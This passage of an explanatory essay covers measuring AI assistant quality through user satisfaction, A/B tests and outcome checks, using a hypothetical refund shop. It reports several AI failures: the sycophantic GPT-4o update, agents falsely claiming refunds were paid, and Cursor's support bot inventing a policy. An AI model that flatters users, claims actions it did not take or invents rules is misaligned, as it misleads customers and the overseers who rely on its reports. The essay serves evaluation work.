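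Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of messages by hand, with the surrounding conversation in view. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.72). The automatic label matched their final decision on 75% of messages overall, 85% of negative ones and 69% of positive ones. The sample had the same number of messages from each category, so 75% isn't the accuracy to expect on ordinary traffic, where neutral messages dominate.

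Finally, they compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether the developer used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.15, which means sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Nam and colleagues are careful about this result and recommend the labels mainly as a way to find conversations worth reading, which seems the right use for them. The developers were also talking to their employer's tool, and customers who want £30 back may be ruder or politer.

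### Swearing, corrections and rephrasing

Some teams look for one unmistakable event, such as swearing, instead of rating the overall mood. According to *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps* (Schäfer, 2026), an article published by Langfuse, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, has shared a chart of how often its users swear. Schäfer calls swearing a "high-signal, zero-ambiguity event" and offers a grading prompt for it, but concedes that most frustrated users don't swear.

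Some ambiguity remains, because the prompt counts swearing at the product as well as at the assistant, and also scores messages that come before the assistant has replied. It would flag a customer whose first message curses the courier over a cracked lamp. If the shop excluded opening messages, it would have a list, probably very short, of conversations that someone should read. In the Google study, about 0.2% of messages were extremely negative, so a shop with 60,000 follow-up messages a month might find 120.

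Schäfer describes two other detectors that should fire more often. One detects disagreement, such as "That's not what I asked" or a rephrased question, but ignores complaints about the product itself and polite requests for a human. The other detects signs that an answer was too thin, such as a request for more detail. The article gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

Follow-up questions can be hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues give them as an example of satisfaction, because a useful answer can make people curious. Someone who asks a history tutor for more is probably enjoying the lesson, but someone who asks a refund assistant "what do you mean, soon?" is probably not satisfied. This difference between products is a good reason to fit the detector to the product's own rated conversations.

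In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such reactions in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from Chatbot Arena. They separated praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, they agreed fairly well on which messages contained positive feedback, negative feedback or none (a kappa of 0.74).

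GPT-4o-mini did much worse at detecting feedback of either kind. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. On an easier test, which included only messages that people had already identified as feedback, it found 69%. A vendor that tested its detector on hand-picked examples could get a similarly flattering result. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better, but the shop should run the harder test before trusting it.

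Praise can also be a poor guide to which replies were good. Liu and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 prompts and found that those followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both the Chatbot Arena and WildChat data. In some of the conversations they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Prompts that drew praise were also of lower quality in the Chatbot Arena data, where many came from people trying to talk the model out of its safety rules. But in WildChat they were the highest-quality group, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to clear, demanding questions.

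The same problem can arise at the shop, where a customer who is refunded £45 for a five-month-old kettle, against the policy, has good reason to say thank you. The shop would then count the assistant's mistake as a success. If it chose its next prompt by how often customers said thank you, it could end up with an assistant that gives every customer a refund.

### The shape of the exchange

All these methods depend on the words of the conversation. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether a conversation's structure also contains information about satisfaction. It used about 2,100 conversations between hired participants and an AI assistant. Participants wrote down their goal for each conversation and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

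The researchers turned each message into an embedding to measure how close in meaning any two messages were. They used these distances and the timestamps to calculate features such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from its goal, and how long the gaps between messages were. They then trained a statistical model called TRACE to predict the rating from these features, without the text.

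The test used 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings and measured how often each method gave the higher score to the conversation that the user had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Right conversation chosen |
|---|---|
| Language model with the full transcript | 70% |
| Structure and timing alone (TRACE) | 68% |
| Both combined | 80% |

Predictions from text and from structure differed on 38.7% of the pairs, so the two methods made different mistakes. When they agreed, they were right about 81% of the time, based on the published averages. This supports the claim that structure adds information. It is weaker evidence that structure is as informative as text, because TRACE was trained on participants' ratings, while the researchers only adjusted the language model's prompt.

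Repetition, measured as two very similar replies from the assistant, was among the clearest signs of a low rating. Ratings were also lower in long conversations. The refund shop could easily measure length and detect repetition, such as an assistant saying "Please provide your order number" three times. But which features were useful depended on the task. Drift from the goal mattered in troubleshooting, while in brainstorming neither drift nor length had a clear linear effect.

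The shop couldn't copy the whole method because its customers don't write down a goal before they start, and the shop would need a few thousand rated conversations to train its own version. The combined method picked the more satisfying conversation 80% of the time, but that figure excludes pairs with equal ratings.

### ChatGPT's good-to-bad ratio

The largest published use of inferred satisfaction comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, with some results running to July. The sample excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18.

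The researchers took one message from each conversation. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5 then received the message with up to ten earlier messages and the next two. It labelled the exchange good, bad or unknown, depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. OpenAI published most of the study's prompts but not the one for this labelling, so outsiders can't tell how it treats a bare "ok" or a repeated question.

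Excluding unknowns, the share of good exchanges rose from about 75% in late 2024 to a little over 80% by July 2025.

ChatGPT may well have improved over those months, since OpenAI released several new models, but the ratio could also rise for other reasons. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, 10% of the satisfied users say thank you, and 30% of the dissatisfied users complain. Thank-yous then outnumber complaints by three to one. If the share of satisfied users who say thank you rises to 14%, perhaps because the assistant now ends its replies with a friendly question, the ratio rises to 4.2 even though nobody is more satisfied.

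What people used ChatGPT for also changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Technical help, which had a ratio of 2.7, shrank from 12% of messages to about 5%, which would raise the overall ratio. Images and other media, which had a ratio of only 1.7, grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it. The highest ratio, above seven, was for self-expression, a category that includes greetings, small talk and role play. People making small talk tend to say pleasant things, so the higher ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at conversation than at programming.

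The validation results call for more caution. Chatterji and colleagues write that their automated labels generally correlate highly with people's guesses. Satisfaction was harder to label, according to figures from the paper's appendix reported in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper's methods. The researchers checked their labels on 149 WildChat conversations, and the people who labelled satisfaction agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13). Gooding and Grefenstette describe the classifier's own agreement with people as marginal and quote the OpenAI paper on "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone".

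Kappas were higher, at 0.72 and 0.74, in the Google and WildChat studies, where researchers labelled what a message expressed, such as a complaint or a correction, and chose samples with many such messages. The low figure comes from judging whether a user was satisfied, often from a next message unrelated to their satisfaction. People can agree that "No, the other order" is a correction and still disagree about whether the customer minded.

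User feedback gives the classifier some support. Chatterji and colleagues report that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than other messages in both the automated labels and users' feedback. Agreement on this broad difference between types of request doesn't show that the classifier would match a user's thumbs rating on a particular reply.

### What a weak label can show

A label that is often wrong about individual customers can still show a large change across many of them. Suppose the refund shop uses a satisfaction estimate like Potteiger's, which flags 31% of unhappy customers and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If 9% of customers are unhappy, the estimate will flag about 5.5% of conversations. If a bad prompt edit doubles the share of unhappy customers to 18%, the estimate will flag about 8.0%.

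With 20,000 conversations before the edit and 20,000 after, the margin of error on the 2.5-point rise is about half a point, so the shop can be confident that something changed. With 200 conversations in each period, the margin is nearly five points and the rise could easily be chance. Weak labels are therefore much more useful for a product with as much traffic as ChatGPT than for a small company in its first month.

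As with the corrected pass rate, this works only if the error rates stay the same. If shorter replies led customers to answer more curtly, the estimate might wrongly flag 6% of contented customers instead of 3%. It would again flag about 8% of conversations, even though no more customers were unhappy. A larger sample would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion.

An A/B test removes some of these risks. Both versions serve the same mix of customers in the same week, and the same grader labels the conversations, so a holiday rush or a change of grader can't explain the difference. The test doesn't help when the new version changes how customers write. An assistant that ends every chat with "Did that solve your problem?" will get more thanks and more complaints than one that doesn't. The shop can check for this by asking a random sample of each version's customers for a rating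 and comparing the label's errors in the two groups.

The label is weak evidence about any single conversation. If the shop sent an apology voucher to every customer this estimate flagged, about half the vouchers would go to happy customers, and more than two thirds of the unhappy customers would get nothing. Flags are more useful for deciding which conversations a person reads first.

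## Does higher satisfaction mean that users were better served?

A satisfaction score can rise because customers get better answers, because more of them get what they came for, or only because the conversations are more pleasant. At the refund shop, a customer is pleased if they feel good about the conversation when it ends. The answer is right if the assistant follows the policy and everything it says is true. The customer's need is met if they end up with what they came for. These can come apart in six ways:

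| What happens | Pleased | Answer right | Need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment for the cracked lamp fails, but the assistant says £30 is on its way and the customer thanks it | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant refunds £45 for the five-month-old kettle, against the policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant correctly sends £30 for the lamp, but the customer's bank account has closed and the money bounces | Yes | Yes | No |
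| The assistant correctly refuses to refund the kettle, and its owner leaves annoyed | No | Yes | No |
| The assistant correctly refunds the lamp after asking for the order number three times | No | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant wrongly refuses to refund the lamp, and the customer gets the £30 by phoning the shop | No | No | Yes |

A satisfaction score would count the first three conversations as successes and the last three as failures. Counting only met needs as successes would also mislead the shop, because the kettle's owner wanted money that the policy doesn't allow. The shop could instead count a case as resolved if the customer received exactly what the policy allows and didn't have to contact the shop about that order again within 14 days. By that definition, only the correct kettle refusal and the slow lamp refund are resolved, and both customers left unhappy.

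### Comparing versions with an A/B test

The shop wants to know whether dropping the photo rule raised the share of resolved cases. An A/B test gives the strongest evidence, because random assignment rules out other causes, such as a sale or a courier strike. The shop's software has to keep returning customers on the same version, so that a repeat contact counts against the right one.

The test needs a lot of customers if the difference is small. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

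n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

where p is the current rate and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a rise in resolved cases from 70% to 71%, the shop needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01², or about 34,000 customers in each group. It can't save on numbers by pairing results, as it did with test cases, because each customer uses only one version.

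If each of the shop's 20,000 monthly conversations comes from a different customer, a test that splits customers evenly between the two versions would take nearly three and a half months. With only a tenth of customers on the new version, the test would take more than nine months, because the smaller group limits the precision. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% requires only about 1,300 customers in each group, which the shop could reach in four days.

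The choice of measure changes what the test can detect. If the shop compares thumbs ratings and 2% of customers leave one, a month of traffic split evenly between the two versions produces about 200 ratings for each. If 80% of those are positive, the test can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. The people who leave ratings may also differ between the versions, since an irritating assistant can prompt some customers to leave a rating and others to close the window.

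The length of the test can change which version wins. Suppose the new version promises that every refund will arrive the next day, although banks take three to five days. At the end of the chat, 84% of its customers are satisfied, compared with 80% for the old version. Over the next two weeks, 15% of its customers contact the shop again, compared with 8% of the old version's. The new version would win a two-day test of satisfaction but lose a test that followed each customer for two weeks.

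The shop should fix the measure and the end date before the test starts. If it checks the results ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. A developer who waits to see the results before choosing among satisfaction, chat length and refunds also makes a false alarm more likely.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

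In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

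OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including work on memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

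OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

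OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use, but none of these measures shows whether the chatbot gave good advice.

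Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try each model by hand, had said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In either case, OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to the testers' impressions.

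The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, from March, which took about 24 hours. But the March version had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so finding that one of these versions was better than the other wouldn't show that it was good enough.

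OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was people's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and list known limitations in its release notes. It had already said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

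The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the test's size, length or results, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer test would have revealed the problem. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and don't prove that most people disliked the update. But the updated model's behaviour was wrong even if most people liked it, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

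The pressure to please users continued after the release of a newer, safer model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Several experiments have tested whether people rate flattering assistants higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified for half of them and as unjustified for the other half.

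Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that, after eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the flattering version of an assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had used the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Both groups were about equally likely to describe their assistant as objective, so many participants probably didn't notice the flattery.

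The comparison may make flattery look more popular than it is, because the other version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" rather than to give a balanced view. Most people would probably dislike that even if they didn't want praise.

A better comparison for this purpose includes a neutral assistant. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had a short conversation with each of three assistants (flattering, neutral and challenging), then chose which they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

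Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be objective, one mildly flattering and one strongly flattering, while the fourth, an ordinary assistant, had no such instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. At the end, the objective version still had 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering version. The versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions without such pressure.

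Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The objective version also scored lower for respect than each of the other three. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they were writing, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. As scored by an automated grader, their emails improved by about the same amount with every version, so flattery had no detectable effect on the result.

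These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people might have liked an assistant that disagreed more warmly.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that more flattery does not always please users. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some decided alone, some first consulted an ordinary AI model, and some first consulted one instructed to be more flattering. People found the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned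 in opposite directions closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

These findings fit together if ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like. Making a model less flattering would then lower its ratings, and making it more flattering would add nothing or put people off. The April update to GPT-4o is an exception, since users in the A/B test preferred a version that flattered them more. A company that chooses versions by satisfaction may therefore find it harder to remove flattery than to keep it from increasing endlessly.

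The same problem arises when the refund assistant has to refuse someone. One version might tell the kettle's owner plainly that the return period has passed, while another says "I'll see what I can do" and does nothing. The second could easily get the better rating at the end of the chat, even though it leaves the customer waiting for a refund that won't come.

### How ratings change once users regret their actions

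Anthropic looked for a similar problem in real conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They call this risk disempowerment potential. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, or write every message that a user sends to a romantic partner.

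Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of roughly 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share fell well below average when the transcript suggested that users had already acted against their values or adopted someone else's moral judgement. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average, presumably because they didn't know that the beliefs were false.

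Part of the drop comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and a user who regrets following the advice is likely to click thumbs-down. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings aren't typical users. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the study can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings.

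A model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the labels. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but that isn't a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The finding is still useful to anyone who collects ratings, because it suggests that it matters when users are asked. A customer whom the assistant has just promised £30 can judge whether it was polite, but can't say whether the money arrived until a few days later.

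### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published some of the best-known figures for a customer-service assistant. Klarna (2024) announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. It also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, down from 11. OpenAI repeated several of these figures on its website, but that isn't independent confirmation, because the assistant ran on OpenAI's technology.

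In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that he now wanted to invest in human support. Klarna did not fully retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. March's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski later clarified his remarks.

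The satisfaction figures and the remarks about quality could both be accurate. Klarna's announcement compares average scores but doesn't say that it assigned customers at random to the assistant or to a person. If the assistant handled more of the easy requests, it could match people's average score while doing worse on every kind of request, as in this invented example:

| | Satisfied, easy requests | Satisfied, hard requests | Share of requests that are easy | Satisfied overall |
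|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 85% | 50% | 90% | 81.5% |
| Human agents | 90% | 60% | 70% | 81% |

The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence than the satisfaction score because it reflects what customers did afterwards. Klarna attributed the fall to more accurate handling of requests, but TechRadar suggested that accuracy might not explain all of it. Customers who give up after a bad answer don't make a repeat inquiry either, and the announcement doesn't say whether the count included phone calls and emails. The shorter times are also ambiguous because a chat can end quickly when the assistant solves the problem or when the customer loses patience.

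Siemiatkowski's remarks don't settle the question either. He gave no figures and was discussing how Klarna organised its customer service as a whole, so his remarks can't show how often the assistant gave wrong answers. Public information shows that Klarna gave the assistant a very large share of its chats and later wanted better human support. To find out whether customers were better served, Klarna would have to assign similar requests at random to the assistant or a person, then compare how often each resolved them correctly and how often customers made contact again through any channel.

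### Checking satisfaction against outcomes

There is still a strong case for asking users, because they often know best whether an assistant helped them. The lamp's owner knows whether the £30 arrived and whether the assistant understood the request, while a model grader has to infer both from the text. Even after its April mistake, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, users' ratings favoured the less flattering model, so people don't always prefer flattery.

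Users' judgement of a refund assistant is also easier to trust than their judgement of a relationship advice chatbot. A customer who expects £30 can check their bank account, whereas a user who adopts a false belief about their family may never find out. The shop can improve its survey by sending it to a random sample of customers a week after the chat and asking "Did you get what you were owed?" instead of "How was your experience?"

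It can then check the answers against outcome measures, facts recorded outside the conversation that show whether the customer's need was met. Each of these measures can also look better while the service gets worse:

| Outcome measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact within 14 days | Broken promises and unclear answers | Customers give up, or they phone and the shop counts only chats |
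| Refunds paid | Whether the money was sent | The assistant pays refunds that the policy forbids |
| Conversations without a transfer to staff | Whether the assistant could finish the job | The assistant makes it hard to reach a person |
| Later purchases | Whether customers still trust the shop | Customers come back because the assistant refunds almost anything |

Later use of the assistant itself is a poor check on satisfaction. In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred the flattering version and more of them came back each day, so comparing the two measures didn't reveal the problem. At the refund shop, frequent use could be a bad sign, since a customer who opens the chat four times in a week is probably still waiting for their money.

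Using several measures makes a false success less likely. In its A/B test of the photo rule, the shop could choose resolved cases as the main measure and set limits on two others in advance. It might release the new version only if resolved cases rise, the share of refunds that break the policy rises by no more than half a percentage point, and phone complaints stay level. Code can check most refunds against the order's date and price. A person would have to judge whether the lamps in a sample of refunds were really broken, because without photos the shop has less evidence of damage.

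The shop has to link each chat to the payment records and phone logs, usually by order number. It also has to wait 14 days after the last customer joins the test before it can count repeat contacts. A team that wants an answer sooner will be tempted to use the satisfaction score instead, so it helps to plan for the delay when scheduling the test.

When the measures disagree, reading individual conversations can show why. If 1,000 customers say they are satisfied and 60 of them contact the shop again about the same order, someone should read those 60 customers' conversations first. Some will have come back with an unrelated question, but others will have thanked the assistant for a refund that never arrived. Conversations with customers who gave a low rating even though the shop resolved their case are also worth reading, because those customers may have received the right refund after answering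 the same question three times.

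## Which failures does a dashboard miss?

The refund shop's dashboard, a page of charts that staff open every morning, can show a 92% pass rate, steady satisfaction and no alerts in a month when some customers never got their refunds. This can happen in several unrelated ways, and a check that exposes one usually misses the others.

### Rare failures

Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations go badly wrong, for example because the assistant gives a customer someone else's address, and the shop scores a random 10% of conversations. Each bad conversation has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the shop scores only 5% of conversations, that chance rises to 60%.

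The grader can also miss a failure that is in the sample. The shop's grader marks about 63% of bad replies as failures, so with 10% of conversations sampled, each bad conversation has a 6.3% chance of being both sampled and marked as a failure. The chance that the shop detects none of the ten is then 52%.

Some serious problems are this rare. Anthropic estimated that about 1 in 6,000 conversations carried a severe risk of Claude leading users to act against their own values. At that rate, the shop's 20,000 monthly conversations would include about three cases, and a 5% sample would pick up one every six months.

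Scoring all 100,000 conversations would cost about $1,500 at LangChain's price for a ready-made grader, and the shop's grader would catch about six of the ten failures. But it also wrongly fails about 9% of good replies, so it would raise about 9,000 false alarms. For a mistake this rare, the cheapest useful check is a few lines of code that look for it in every conversation, for example by flagging a postal address that doesn't belong to the customer. Such code finds only mistakes that somebody thought of, in a form it can recognise.

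### False alarms

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common the failure is:

share of alarms that are right = r × Se / [r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)]

Here r is the failure rate, Se (sensitivity) is the share of real failures that the alarm flags, and Sp (specificity) is the share of sound conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.5% of conversations, and an alarm catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. In 20,000 conversations, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 995 other conversations, so only about 8% of its 1,085 flags would be correct. Reading all the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take 36 hours, and staff who find eleven false alarms for every real failure may stop reading carefully. For half of its flags to be correct, the alarm could wrongly flag only 0.45% of the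 conversations without the failure.

Real detectors have similar error rates. Advani trained a simple program to find false claims of success from the words and word pairs in agents' messages. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half its flags were right. Those figures imply that about 7% of the conversations contained a false claim and that the program wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If only 0.5% of conversations contained a false claim, about 6% of the same program's flags would be right.

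A second check of flagged conversations can remove many false flags. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real programming sessions for moments when a developer had to correct an agent, and the model flagged 29,896. A second pass by the same model kept only 53.9% of them, and two experts who read 200 of those judged 93% to be genuine. Many of the first flags were wrong because the developer hadn't minded what the agent did, or because the log didn't contain the events attributed to the agent.

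Before relying on an alarm, the shop should read 50 random flags and count how many are right, which takes less than two hours. This won't reveal the ten failures that the alarm missed in the example. A second pass over the flags that also catches 90% of failures would lose another nine.

### Customers who say nothing

Suppose out of 1,000 customers, 550 thank the assistant, 50 complain and 400 leave without doing either. Some of the 400 got their refund and had nothing to add, while others gave up. Even if everyone who said thank you was content, the share of unhappy customers could be anywhere from 5% to 45%.

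In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many failures users don't openly signal. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled about 63% of 100,000 English WildChat conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of those failures the user gave no open sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. An alert that relied on complaints and corrections would catch the remaining 12%.

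The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain afterward. Among longer conversations, the silent share of failures was 50%. The labels also come from a model that read a summary of tagged signals instead of the conversation. Two models agreed well when they worked from the same summaries (a kappa of 0.84) but less well when they read the conversations themselves (0.62). The chats date from 2023 and 2024. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same prompts, they failed much less often. Most of their failures were still silent, but the users never saw those replies and so couldn't have objected to them. Half is probably the better figure for a chat assistant whose customers usually write more than once, and at that rate an alarm based on complaints would still miss far too many failures to be enough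 on its own.

Users who keep writing may not reveal their dissatisfaction either. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. It used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One dissatisfied user's whole reaction was the word "SHORTER". The score is roughly the share of flagged replies that users had also marked, averaged over strict and loose settings. Guessing would score 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method scored 33%. A small model that read only the assistant's reply, without the user's reaction, scored 32%.

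People misled by a confident error are even harder to find, because they don't know anything is wrong. In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", an AI bot, calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

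The mistake became known because a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Both Goldman and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* mention reports of cancelled subscriptions, but neither gives a number.

The published accounts don't describe Anysphere's monitoring, so they aren't evidence that a dashboard failed, but one could easily have missed this error. The email answered the question clearly, and a grader without a list of Cursor's real policies would have had no reason to fail it. A customer who believed the email had no reason to argue. The invented policy also gave a false explanation for a real bug, which might have delayed the repair if nobody had compared their experiences in public.

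The shop can pick 50 of the 400 silent customers at random, look up their orders and phone calls, and ask each a week later whether they got what they were owed. If 15 didn't, the failure rate among silent customers is about 30%, give or take 13 points. This still misses customers who believed the assistant when it wrongly refused them, since they will say the shop owed them nothing. To find those cases, a model can list every rule the assistant stated during the week, and a person can compare any unfamiliar ones with the written policy. That would catch an invented policy like Sam's, but not a real policy applied to the wrong order.

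### Events outside the conversation

The owner of the cracked lamp reads that £30 is on its way, but the payment system has no record of it. Advani's collection includes a similar airline case, in which the agent reports a $686 refund that isn't in the database.

People who read an agent's conversations can't reliably tell which ones failed. In *GAUGE*, an Amazon study (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 simulated airline and retail conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the 40 they rated satisfactory, 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so conversations with good ratings were no more likely to have succeeded. The sample of 40 is small, and the raters were judging conversations they hadn't taken part in. But when the researchers deliberately impaired an agent, for example by cutting off its replies, its success rate fell from 66%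 to 5%, while satisfaction scores from people and models hardly changed.

Giving the grader more evidence helps. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed. Of the conversations the grader accepted after reading only the chat, 32.7% had failed. When it also had the tool calls and the customer's goal, 20.0% of those it accepted had failed. An alert for conversations that break off early would miss almost all of the failures in this set, because 96.5% of them ended normally.

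Graders look better in these results than in Advani's, where even the full task specification didn't help. This may be partly because Bodhwani and colleagues used newer models and counted every kind of failure, including those where the agent admits it can't help. Advani found that graders detect admitted failures much more easily than false claims. A grader with a respectable overall record may therefore still mark the lamp conversation as a pass.

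Advani's word-counting program detected false claims of success better than the graders did, though one comparison exaggerates its lead. When each flagged 10% of conversations, the program caught 72% of the false claims and the best grader caught 13%. But judging by the published figures, about 45% of the grader's test conversations contained a false claim, so even a perfect grader could have caught no more than about 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations. On the fairer test of telling false successes from real ones in pairs, the program was right about 83% of the time and the best grader 64%. However, the program relied on the vocabulary of its subject, and its score on this test fell to about 69% when it was moved between airline and retail conversations without new examples.

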